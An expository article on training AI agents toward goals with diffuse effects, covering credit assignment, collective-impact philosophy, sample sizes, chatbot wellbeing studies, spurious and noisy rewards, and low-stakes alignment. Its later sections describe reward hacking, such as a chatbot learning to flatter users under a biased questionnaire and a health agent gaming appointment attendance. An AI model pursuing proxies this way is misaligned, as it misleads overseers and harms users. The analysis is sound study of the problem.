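# Training agents on goals whose consequences are diffuse and weakly tied to individual actions

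## What it means for consequences to be diffuse

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually learns to favour actions that scored well. This works well when the score comes soon after the action, as in a video game, but poorly when the goal is to lower emissions, improve public health or make users' lives better, because each of these outcomes depends on millions of decisions and any single decision has very little effect.

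Three hypothetical agents can serve as examples. The first controls the heating in a house. At four in the afternoon, it can warm the rooms immediately or wait an hour, when stronger wind will let the power grid burn less gas. The second works for a health programme that has more patients than its nurses can phone. Each morning it chooses which patients the nurses call, and the programme's goal is to have fewer people in hospital next year. The third is a chatbot. When a user writes that she has quarrelled with her sister, it can take her side or ask what her sister might have meant. Its developers hope the user will be better off a year from now.

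The *true outcome* is the result the designers care about, such as carbon dioxide avoided, hospital stays prevented, or the user's wellbeing in a year. An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, and is usually a trained neural network. At each step of training, the agent receives a number called the *reward*. For the thermostat, this might be the negative of the grid's emissions in that hour. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, such as one winter, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

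Suppose the winter's return is high. Mild weather and a nuclear plant that came back early from repairs both helped, and the thermostat's one-hour delay on a Tuesday in January may have helped too. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021), and how much each contributed.

A *diffuse consequence* is an effect on the true outcome that is very small for each decision and matters only when many decisions combine. Let *σ* be the ordinary spread (standard deviation) of the true outcome, *d* the average change in the outcome caused by one decision with everything else running as usual, and *D* the average change when the policy switches all its decisions at once. Consequences are diffuse when *d*/*σ*, the *effect size* of a single decision, is tiny but *D* is large enough to care about. *D* need not equal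 the sum of the *d*'s.

Made-up but reasonable figures show the scale. If delaying the heating by an hour saves 0.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and the region's daily emissions vary by 1,000 tonnes for other reasons, one delay saves one five-millionth of that variation. If 100,000 homes do the same every day for a year, they save 7,300 tonnes.

Reinforcement learning has mostly succeeded on problems where outcomes are easier to measure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that the systems that succeeded in the field consistently had a high volume of repeated decisions, dense logs, and outcomes that a practicable experiment could measure. Diffuse goals also involve many decisions, but their outcomes are hard to measure. David Silver and Richard Sutton's proposal to reward agents with signals from the real world would bring more of this difficulty into training.

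### Four problems that look similar

Feedback can fail in other ways, and a remedy for one failure often does not help with another. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists delayed rewards and sparse (rare) rewards as separate issues. Noisy measurements and vague goals are also separate issues, and each of the four can occur alone.

A combination lock has a rare reward. Nearly every attempt fails, but the right one opens the door at once, so it is clear which attempt worked. A command to a spacecraft near Mars has a delayed reward, because the antenna turns exactly as instructed but the confirmation arrives twenty minutes later. A machine that fills sacks of flour and weighs them on a faulty scale has a noisy measurement. Each sack holds what the machine poured, and a better scale would fix the problem. An agent that picks the mural for a town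 square has a contested goal, since its choice has a large, immediate and visible effect but the townspeople disagree about whether that effect is good.

A consequence can be diffuse even when the goal is clear and the reward is frequent, prompt and exact. In a traffic example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a commuter who drives to work when he could have taken the bus might hold up a thousand other people by two seconds each. Suppose the goal is to reduce the total time lost, and road sensors time every journey perfectly and report the total within the hour. The commuter's 2,000 seconds would still be hard to detect among the hours that rain and roadworks add or remove on any given morning. Better sensors would not help, because travel times really do vary that much. More frequent rewards may not help either if, as *An Information-Theoretic Perspective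 on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues, the underlying problem is a lack of information linking actions to returns.

In practice, these problems occur together. The chatbot has a diffuse effect on an outcome that appears a year later, that a questionnaire measures poorly, and that people define differently.

### Thin spread and thresholds

An effect may be faint because each decision changes the outcome only slightly. It may also be faint because the outcome changes only at a threshold, so that nearly all decisions change nothing and a rare one changes a great deal. Philosophers have debated both kinds of case for decades, because a person whose flight or vote changes nothing seems to have no reason to skip the flight or cast the vote. Julia Nefsky's 2019 survey of the debate, which the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) examines, draws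 a similar distinction between tiny chances of making a difference and chances of making only a tiny difference.

The best-known case of thin spread is Parfit's Harmless Torturers. At first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but the thousand together cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thought it absurd to acquit them. He believed that pain can grow by amounts too small to notice, in which case each torturer adds a thousandth of a severe pain to each of a thousand people and does as much harm as before. For readers who reject imperceptible pains, he argued that the torturers act wrongly because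 of what they do together.

An agent whose effects spread like this has a fairly good chance of learning from them. Everything else that influences the outcome obscures the agent's small effect, but that effect is the same in every trial, so averaging over enough trials will reveal it.

Shelly Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that purely imperceptible cases do not exist. He imagines a victim on a machine with a thousand switches who is asked at each setting whether he is in pain. At zero he answers no, and at a thousand he answers yes. If every setting felt just like its neighbour, his answer could never change, so at least one switch must alter how he feels. The change may be slight. Kagan suggests that the victim might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. A chatbot that trains on its users' ratings would get feedback of this kind, detectable only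 across many ratings.

Kagan concluded that all such cases involve triggers somewhere, and that they can be handled by calculating expected consequences in the ordinary way. His example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on the order. But a customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1-in-25 chance of causing the butcher to order 25 more birds, so the expected effect of a purchase is one more bird ordered, the same as if the butcher ordered them singly.

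Credit for an outcome depends on what would have happened otherwise, as Kagan shows with a butcher who orders one crate of chickens for every 25 he sells. If 67 people buy a chicken today, he orders two crates, and he would have ordered two had any one of them stayed at home, so no single purchase mattered, not even the fiftieth. If exactly 50 people buy, every purchase mattered, because he would have ordered only one crate had any one of them stayed at home. A training method that credits whichever action came just before the order increased will therefore assign credit incorrectly.

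The two kinds of faintness can have equal averages and still look quite different to a learner. Compare a decision that is certain to add 1 unit with another that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of adding 1,000:

- The certain effect has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.
- The gamble has a mean of 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1. The mean of its square is 1/1,000 × 1,000² = 1,000, and subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of 999.

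The same sum gives 24 for Kagan's crate, and *T* − 1 for any threshold of size *T*.

Without outside noise, a learner would see the certain effect on its first attempt. After 100 attempts at the gamble, there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing has happened, and the learner will rate the decision as worthless. Otherwise it has seen at least one jump and will rate the decision at ten times its true value or more. Outside noise shrinks this contrast between the two decisions. If other causes give the outcome a variance of a million, the gamble raises it only to 1,000,999, so the learner needs practically the same number of trials for either decision.

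Training aims at the average return, so Kagan's arithmetic suits it, whether or not it is sound as ethics. Small risks also matter more when they recur often. Parfit pointed out that a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe matters to a nuclear engineer. Reactors have many components and run for many days, so the risk soon arises a million times. The same is true of small risks in a policy that serves millions of users.

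### When a single act does nothing

*The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016) summarises Nefsky's 2011 reply to Kagan, in which she argued that in some cases one act has no chance of making a difference. Suppose each angler in a village takes one fish too many and the stock collapses. Kagan assumes that one particular fish triggered the collapse. Nefsky answers that there may be no sharp line between a population that can replenish itself and one that cannot. Her other example is a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. Someone raises the voltage one nanovolt at a time, and near the first kilovolt, within the meter's margin of error, the display changes. Nefsky holds that some mechanical or environmental accident determines when the display changes, and that we cannot attribute the change to the last nanovolt.

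The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answered her in the blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013). He argued that although the word "healthy" may be vague, each fish the anglers remove leaves the population slightly less able to recover. He also argued that if the chance conditions at that moment are held fixed, there must be some lowest voltage at which the meter's display would have flipped, so some nanovolt made the difference, even if it was an earlier one.

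For training, Chappell's argument is more convincing where the reward depends on a physical quantity. Jitter in the meter helps because it turns a sharp step into a slope, where every nanovolt slightly raises the chance of a flip, and a long series of trials can measure that slope. Nefsky's worry still applies where the reward is a coarse verdict, such as "healthy" or "satisfied", which stays the same through thousands of decisions.

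Whether a single act makes a difference also depends on which effect is measured. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) borrows from Kagan a distinction between the underlying dimension, which single acts add to, and the outcome that matters morally. With climate change, the underlying dimension is greenhouse gas in the air and the outcome is harm. A car trip certainly adds gas, but it may not add harm. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky remarks that a sea higher by a trillionth of a metre may do no more damage. Designers who choose tonnes of carbon dioxide as the thermostat's true outcome are measuring the underlying dimension rather than harm, which makes small contributions easier to count.

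Mark Budolfson accepts thresholds for the sake of argument but disputes the probabilities. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) he imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. Crossing that threshold means 5,000 more shirts, so a purchase would cause one extra shirt on average only if its chance of being decisive were 1 in 5,000. Anyone who knows Richard's sales knows that the chance is far smaller. If sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, it is about 1 in 80 billion. Kagan had granted that a customer with inside knowledge of the day's sales might do no expected harm. Budolfson argues that we nearly always know something similar, because real supply chains contain waste and slack that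 reliably absorb a single purchase.

This is the most serious objection for anyone who trains an agent. On those figures, the expected effects of 4,000 separate purchases add up to about a four-thousandth of a shirt, but if Richard gets 4,000 extra customers in one month, he will almost certainly print 5,000 more shirts. An agent that tests its decisions one at a time would correctly learn that each has no effect, but it would miss the effect of the policy as a whole.

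How often real systems behave like Richard's is an empirical question. Budolfson says that switching off the lights at home has essentially no expected effect on how much power the plants produce, but he cites no engineering evidence, and a grid has to balance supply and demand from moment to moment, which suggests that the effect is small rather than absent. The thermostat might still have little effect for a different reason, which Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, calls pre-emption. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, firms buy permits for each tonne they emit. When one household uses less, its suppliers need fewer permits, and other firms buy the spare ones and emit the gas instead. Not all emissions need permits, so Venkatesh expects a saving of one tonne to lower the total by less than a tonne. Where the offset is complete, *D* and *d* are both zero,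 so the effect is absent rather than diffuse, and no amount of data will reveal a benefit.

Nefsky concludes that one usually cannot judge a single drive, because only people's choices over time show whether they meet their climate duties. Designers training an agent on a diffuse goal can likewise judge many decisions together, or they can look for a clearer signal about a single decision. *Aggregation* scores a large batch of decisions, pooled across people or days, so that small effects add up before anyone measures them. *Variance reduction* removes from the training signal the variation that the decision did not cause. An *intermediate target* is an earlier or clearer quantity that training rewards in place of the true outcome, such as whether a patient keeps her next appointment. *Process-based supervision* rewards a decision for how good it looks to an overseer (a person or another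 model) when the agent makes it, without waiting for its results.

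## How much evidence a faint effect requires

Suppose the chatbot's developers want to know whether a new policy leaves users better off than the old one. They randomly assign users to one of the two policies, wait a year, and compare the two groups' average scores on a wellbeing questionnaire. The averages will differ even if the policies are equally good, because no two groups of people are alike. The groups must be large enough for a real difference to stand out from chance differences.

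### The sample-size formula

With *n* people in each group, the difference between the two averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of *σ*√(2/*n*), which is its *standard error*. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, since chance alone would produce so large a gap only 5 per cent of the time. They also usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which is the experiment's *power*. Luck can make the measured difference smaller than the true one, but in 80 per cent of experiments it falls short by no more than 0.84 standard errors. The true difference therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. If *δ* is the effect size, the true difference is *δσ*, and so

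*δσ* = (1.96 + 0.84) × *σ*√(2/*n*), which gives *n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*δ*² ≈ 15.7/*δ*².

Because the effect size is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many people. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations needs 1,568 people per group, and an effect of 0.03 needs about 17,400. If the 0.03 is the sum of 1,000 equal effects, one from each decision the chatbot makes for a user over the year, then each decision contributes 0.00003. Detecting the effect of one decision would take about 17 billion people per group, so the two groups together would need more than four times the world's population.

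The thermostat's effect is even harder to detect. One house's delay saves a five-millionth of the ordinary variation in the region's daily emissions, so the formula gives about 390 trillion days with the delay and as many without, or roughly a trillion years of each. If all 100,000 homes delay together on randomly chosen days, they save 20 tonnes a day, an effect size of 0.02. This reduces the number of days needed by a factor of ten billion, but the test still takes 39,200 days of each kind, or more than two centuries in all.

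### Effects that researchers have measured

Recent experiments on social media and chatbots have found effects about as small as those in the chatbot example. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five feed-ranking algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A browser extension reordered, removed or added posts, while a control group kept the platforms' own ranking. For example, one algorithm inserted news from credible outlets, and another promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults. On average, the algorithms lowered an index of affective polarization (hostility between the two parties' supporters) by 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing.

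By the formula, an effect of 0.027 needs about 21,500 people per group, and the control group had about 2,700. Baseline surveys made up for much of the shortfall, but the result was still close to the limit of detection. The paper reports a *p*-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large) below 0.05 for this result and below 0.01 for some others. If the value for this result was between 0.01 and 0.05, the standard error was between 0.010 and 0.014, and an identical experiment would reach significance only 50 to 73 per cent of the time, even if the true effect were exactly 0.027.

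In its announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team acknowledges that the data cannot show which of the five algorithms worked best. An agent choosing among them could not tell either after six months. The team also expects a larger effect if a platform adopted such an algorithm for everyone, because the extension could not alter feeds on phones, less polarized people share less polarizing posts, and journalists and politicians might adapt what they write. If so, switching the whole policy would do more than the sum of its separate effects.

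Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, as a control, one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group and led people to meet others in person more often. It had no significant effect on their emotional state or broader measures of wellbeing.

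With effects this small, ordinary flaws in an experiment matter more. In the deactivation study, 86 per cent of the two-week group completed the final survey but only 74 per cent of the control group did, perhaps because the two-week group stood to earn an $80 bonus and the control group less than $6. Drop-out could account for the whole result only if loneliness had fallen by about 0.7 standard deviations more among the extra 12 per cent who left the control group than among those who stayed. That is a lot for two weeks, so drop-out probably does not explain the finding, but a difference half that size would account for half of it. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they reweighted the data to allow for drop-out.

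In a 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. After adjustment for time spent, people who used either voice ended slightly less lonely than those who used text, with regression coefficients of 0.03 and 0.04 on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 4.

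Loneliness also fell slightly across all conditions, but every participant used a chatbot, so the season could have caused the fall. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier. They chose how much to use it, however, so the loneliness may have come first, and a larger sample would not settle which did. In a companion study, OpenAI analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and correlated features of the conversations with users' survey answers. These correlations have the same weakness.

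### What a baseline survey adds

Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect effects of 0.3 or more, and they had about 310 people per group instead of 1,568. They could still detect an effect of 0.10 because they measured everyone's loneliness before the experiment and then surveyed them repeatedly.

Most differences in loneliness between people persist. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the coefficient linking loneliness at the start to loneliness at the end was 0.88. If scores are about as spread out at the end as at the start, this is also roughly the correlation between them, *ρ*. A policy cannot have caused differences that existed before it began, so researchers can compare each person's final score with the score that the baseline predicts. This leaves 1 − *ρ*², or about 23%, of the original variance, and reduces the required sample to the same fraction of its original size.

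| Effect size | People per group, final survey only | People per group, with a baseline (*ρ* = 0.88) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 174 | 39 |
| 0.10 | 1,568 | 354 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 3,900 |
| 0.00003 (one of 1,000 decisions) | 17 billion | 3.9 billion |

The deactivation study had close to the sample size in the second row, and its repeated surveys averaged out some of the day-to-day variation in people's answers. A baseline survey, the simplest form of variance reduction, can therefore make an experiment on a whole policy practical. An experiment on a single decision would still need billions of people, even if the baseline survey cut the required sample to a quarter.

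### "No effect found" is not "no effect"

A result that is not significant may mean that the effect is absent or that the experiment was too small to detect it. The width of the confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) helps to tell these apart. In a follow-up survey two weeks after the deactivation study ended, the people who had given up AI for longer reported an emotional state 0.076 standard deviations better, with a *p*-value of 0.294. These two numbers imply a 95 per cent interval from about −0.07 to 0.22. The data are therefore compatible with anything from slight harm to a benefit larger than the reduction in loneliness that the study did detect.

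The same caution applies to the ranking experiment, which would probably have missed a change of 0.02 in wellbeing, in either direction, if its wellbeing index was about as precise as its polarization index. A change that small is trivial for one person but may matter across a platform with a billion users. The extension logged the active page every minute, so it did detect that people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.32 more on X. Developers who act only on significant results will therefore respond to changes in time spent long before they respond to changes in wellbeing.

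### Information sparsity

Developers sometimes try to help a struggling agent by giving it rewards more often. This fails if the extra rewards do not depend on what the agent does. Dilip Arumugam, Peter Henderson and Pierre-Luc Bacon illustrate the point in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* with a task whose reward is nearly always zero. Add a constant *c* to the reward at every step, and the agent receives feedback all the time. But in a run of *H* steps, every return rises by exactly *cH*, whatever the agent did. The gap between a good action and a bad one is unchanged, and so are the best policy and the difficulty of finding it. (If the agent can end a run early, the constant does alter behaviour, since it pays the agent to prolong the run.)

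They locate the real obstacle in the *mutual information* between actions and returns, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the return. For an action *a* in a situation *s*, let *p*(*Z* | *s*, *a*) be the distribution of returns *Z* that follow it, and *p*(*Z* | *s*) the distribution averaged over all the actions the policy might take. The mutual information is

*I*(*A*; *Z* | *S*) = the average of *D*[*p*(*Z* | *s*, *a*) ‖ *p*(*Z* | *s*)],

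where *D*[· ‖ ·] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the average runs over the situations and actions that the policy encounters. A task is *ε-information-sparse* if this quantity is at most *ε*, a small number, for every policy with which learning might begin.

A rare reward usually makes a task information-sparse because a beginner scores zero whatever it does. In a large maze, a bonus for getting closer to the exit fixes this, since nearly every step then changes the return. A diffuse goal like the thermostat's is information-sparse for a different reason, which is that the return varies a great deal from run to run but almost none of the variation comes from any one action. This lack of information also lasts longer. Once a maze agent has found the exit a few times, its return depends on its moves, whereas the weather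 and the power plants cause as much variation for an expert thermostat as for a beginner.

Mutual information also explains why the sample-size formula contains a square. Suppose two actions are equally likely and their returns follow bell curves with averages *δ* standard deviations apart. When *δ* is small, each trial yields about 0.18*δ*² bits of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For one of the chatbot's 1,000 decisions, that is less than a billionth of a bit. The number of trials that the formula prescribes yields about 5.7 bits in total, whatever the size of the effect. Because the information per trial shrinks with the square of *δ*, a fainter effect needs more trials to reach that total.

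### Training on random rewards

An experimenter can wait for enough data before drawing a conclusion, but a training algorithm changes the policy after every batch. In a common method for language models, the model generates several answers to the same question and a checker scores them. The algorithm then makes the answers that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely. If the scores are pure noise, these changes cancel on average, but they do not cancel exactly in any single run, so the policy drifts.

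A real effect pushes the policy in the same direction at each update, so its influence grows in proportion to the number of updates, while random drift grows only with the square root of that number. The effect therefore eventually exceeds the drift, but only after on the order of 1/*δ*² updates, which is about a billion for one of the chatbot's decisions. Even if the chatbot tried each of two options a million times, the better option would have the higher average only 50.8 per cent of the time.

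Drift can also strengthen a model's existing tendencies. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems with deliberately useless rewards. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 percentage points on the standard MATH-500 test when rewarded for correct answers. It gained 21.4 points when a coin toss decided the reward, and 24.1 when it was rewarded for matching a wrong solution. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly gained little from useless rewards or got worse.

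The researchers traced part of the gain to the Qwen model's habit of writing Python code in its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It did this in 65 per cent of answers before training and in about 90 per cent or more after training on useless rewards. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time and answers without code 28.0 per cent, so more code meant more correct answers. This habit cannot explain the whole gain. If every answer had used code and the code answers had been no more accurate than before, accuracy would have risen by only 11.5 points, about half of the actual gain.

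Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards strengthen one habit in particular because of clipping, a safeguard that limits how much one update can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). The limit is proportional to the token's current probability. With a 20 per cent limit, a token can rise from 0.50 to 0.60, but a rarer one can rise only from 0.02 to 0.024, so common behaviour has more room to grow. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that this bias is too weak to act as a meaningful learning signal. They found that clipping instead makes the model's output less varied, which does not by itself improve accuracy.

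Another explanation is test contamination, where the model's original training data included the test questions and answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen's gains to recalling memorized answers. Shao and colleagues' own results offer some support. On questions from a 2025 competition, which were newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. But its tests count every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what they are meant to show.

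Contamination cannot explain every case. Chen and colleagues also found gains in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found them on newly generated arithmetic problems. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of the same OLMo model, saved at different points in its original training, on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later version gained more on average (13.7 points against 2.9 with one set of answers, and 4.5 against 0.6 with the other), so what a model learns from noise depends partly on the model itself. It also depends on luck. In a separate experiment, the later version started at 13.5 per cent accuracy, and four of eight runs ended between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent. For versions saved later still, the average change was sometimes negative.

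Mao and colleagues also proved that a reward chosen at random, independently of the answer and of everything before it, carries no information about correctness. Changing the definition of a correct answer would leave the probability of every possible course of training unchanged. Similarly, when a diffuse goal makes the reward nearly independent of each decision, a short training run would go almost the same way if the designers had chosen the opposite goal. The model's score might still improve, as Qwen's did, because some existing habit happened to help.

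### Rewards that are mostly noise

The reward for a diffuse goal carries some signal, and even a small amount makes a difference. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models training with a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. Let *J* be the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, so that a perfect checker has a *J* of 1 and a coin toss has a *J* of 0. In this model, accuracy rises towards 100 per cent when *J* is positive, does not change when *J* is zero, and collapses when *J* is negative. As long as *J* stays positive, noise slows learning but does not change the final accuracy. Experiments with a small language model that wrote Python programs showed the same reversal at *J* = 0.

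This is encouraging for diffuse goals, but the model describes the policy's average movement and leaves out random drift. Suppose the chatbot gets a reward whenever a user's wellbeing a year later is above the median. For a decision with an effect of 0.00003, *J* is about 0.000012, and learning is roughly 80,000 times slower than with a perfect checker. Over any realistic training run, drift would move the policy far more than the signal would.

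Experiments with stronger signals give mixed results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards in language-model training. In one study, a Qwen model reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 after the experimenters reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.9 per cent without errors. But a Llama model in the same study collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30 per cent, where *J* was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower progress. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, as it always is in practice.

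Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, but errors that the model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one arithmetic experiment, a flaw that rewarded any answer containing the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6 per cent to 0.6. With a diffuse goal, even a very slight flaw of this kind could outweigh the true effect. If a questionnaire consistently scores flattered users 0.001 standard deviations too high, the error is negligible in a survey but more than thirty times the true effect of one of the chatbot's decisions, so the chatbot will learn to flatter users before it learns to pursue the intended goal.

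### The low-stakes argument

If no single decision matters much, developers may be able to correct mistakes after they happen. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed this idea in a 2021 essay, *Low-stakes alignment*. He called a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. A system will make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but each does little harm. The developers collect examples, score them and retrain, and the mistakes stop before they add up to much. The developers then need only find a reward that scores decisions correctly and keep training.

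Diffuse goals meet the first half of this condition almost by definition, at least when the effects are spread thinly. A policy that runs a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe does not meet it. The second half is harder to meet, because correction has to be fast compared with the period over which harm accumulates, and fainter effects take longer to correct.

The sample-size formula shows how much harm builds up before developers can detect it. Suppose a new policy makes each user worse off by *δ* standard deviations, and the developers compare its users with a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old policy. They need about 15.7/*δ*² people on the new policy to detect the harm. Each loses *δ*, so the total loss by then is about 15.7/*δ*. For an effect of 0.10, this is 157 standard deviations of wellbeing, summed over everyone affected. For an effect of 0.03, it is 523. A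 milder harm does more total damage before detection because many more people experience it first. Once an effect is too faint to detect even among all of a service's users, the total shrinks with the effect, because the number of people affected cannot grow further. The total is therefore largest for effects near the limit of what the developers can detect.

These figures also assume that the developers can measure the harm at once. If the true outcome is wellbeing a year later, the policy affects its users for a year before the first results arrive. In the deactivation study, people who gave up AI for two weeks felt more competent and more autonomous than the control group at the follow-up survey, though neither difference was significant when the experiment ended. Retraining changes only future decisions, so it can't undo earlier harm such as carbon dioxide already emitted or a friendship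 that faded while the chatbot was taking its user's side.

Christiano's argument does not require the reward to come from outcomes. In process-based supervision, an overseer judges each decision directly and can give a clear signal within minutes. Retraining can then fix any mistake the overseer recognizes, but not one the overseer shares. If overseers slightly overrate replies that take the user's side, every round of retraining will reinforce the error. To detect a resulting harm of 0.03 standard deviations, the developers would have to follow about 35,000 users for a year, or about 8,000 if they had surveyed them at the start.

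## When a training signal stands for a different goal

If a chatbot's overseers overrate replies that side with the user, its training scores will rise as it learns to side with users. This is *goal substitution*, in which training in effect favours a different goal from the stated one while the training score looks good. It is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Writers usually trace the law to a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart.

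Machine-learning researchers call the stand-in measure a *proxy* and its failure *reward hacking*. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this failure usually develops. Early in training, outputs with high scores tend to be better. Further training pushes the model towards unusual outputs that get most of their score from superficial features.

### Slow learning and useful bias

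An agent can perform poorly even when its training signal stands for the right goal. Suppose the best possible policy for the health programme would prevent 1,000 hospital stays a year, but an agent trained on hospital stays learns so little from a year of data that it prevents only 50. The agent is learning slowly from a weak but correct signal, and more data would improve its policy.

Now suppose that another agent trains on kept appointments and prevents 300 hospital stays. It will never prevent 1,000, because some patients keep every appointment and still fall ill when a phone call would have helped. The signal is biased, but the programme should use it, because training on the unbiased signal prevents fewer stays with the data available.

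The bias becomes goal substitution if further training keeps raising attendance while hospital stays stop falling or start to rise. This could happen if the agent learns to direct its calls to patients who would have come anyway. A signal whose bias is worth accepting in the first year of training can therefore become a substitute goal by the third.

Rad and colleagues note that a checker's error rates may drift as the policy changes, so errors that at first only slow learning may later push it in the wrong direction.

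### Three tests

Three tests help to tell these cases apart:

- *Direction:* averaged over noise, does each update move the policy the way the true goal would?
- *Best policy:* is the same policy best under the signal and under the true outcome?
- *Distance:* does the agreement survive when the policy moves far from the behaviour on which the developers checked it?

The direction test separates noise from bias. Let *V* be the expected true return and *E* the expected total error in the reward over a run. In a standard policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy in whatever direction raises the expected return fastest, the average update is

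∇*V* + ∇*E*,

where ∇ marks the direction in which a small change of policy raises a quantity fastest. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that averaging over more runs reduces the random variation around this sum but leaves ∇*E* in place. An error that is the same for every policy does no harm, because its ∇*E* is zero. Other errors matter more as the goal gets fainter, because ∇*V* shrinks and ∇*E* need not. If a questionnaire overrates flattered users by more than thirty times the effect of one good decision, averaging over a million users cuts the noise a thousandfold but leaves that ratio unchanged.

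The best-policy test is about where training would end up if it ran for long enough. Potential-based shaping, which adds interim rewards that cancel out over a run, passes this test by design, but discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, can fail it.

A signal can fail the direction test and still pass this one. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved that training on a proxy with certain errors can raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Suppose the chatbot has three possible replies to a question. It gives a useless reply worth 0 69 per cent of the time, a mediocre one worth 0.6 30 per cent of the time, and an excellent one worth 1 only 1 per cent of the time, so the average reward is 0.19. In the simplest version of their model, training strengthens a reply at a rate equal to its probability times the amount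 by which its reward exceeds the average. That rate is 0.30 × 0.41 = 0.123 for the mediocre reply and only 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.008 for the excellent one, so the chatbot shifts towards the mediocre reply and can keep favouring it for a very long time. If a proxy wrongly scores the mediocre reply as 0, training strengthens only the excellent reply, because no other reply beats the average.

Their proofs assume a single prompt and exact gradients, though experiments with language models supported some of the implications. For example, rewarding partly correct answers can hurt a model that starts out much more likely to produce them than fully correct ones. Whether an error helps depends on the starting policy and the learning algorithm as well as the proxy. With a faint goal, developers could seldom exploit helpful errors deliberately, because they would first have to know which replies are mediocre.

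### Why almost any proxy can be hacked

A proxy would be safe if raising it could never lower the true outcome. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this idea by defining a proxy and a true reward as *hackable* if one policy has a higher expected return than another under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

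Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable because it never gives a higher score to the outcome the owner likes less, though it sometimes scores two outcomes equally when the owner prefers one. A proxy that gives a point for the attic alone is hackable, because it scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

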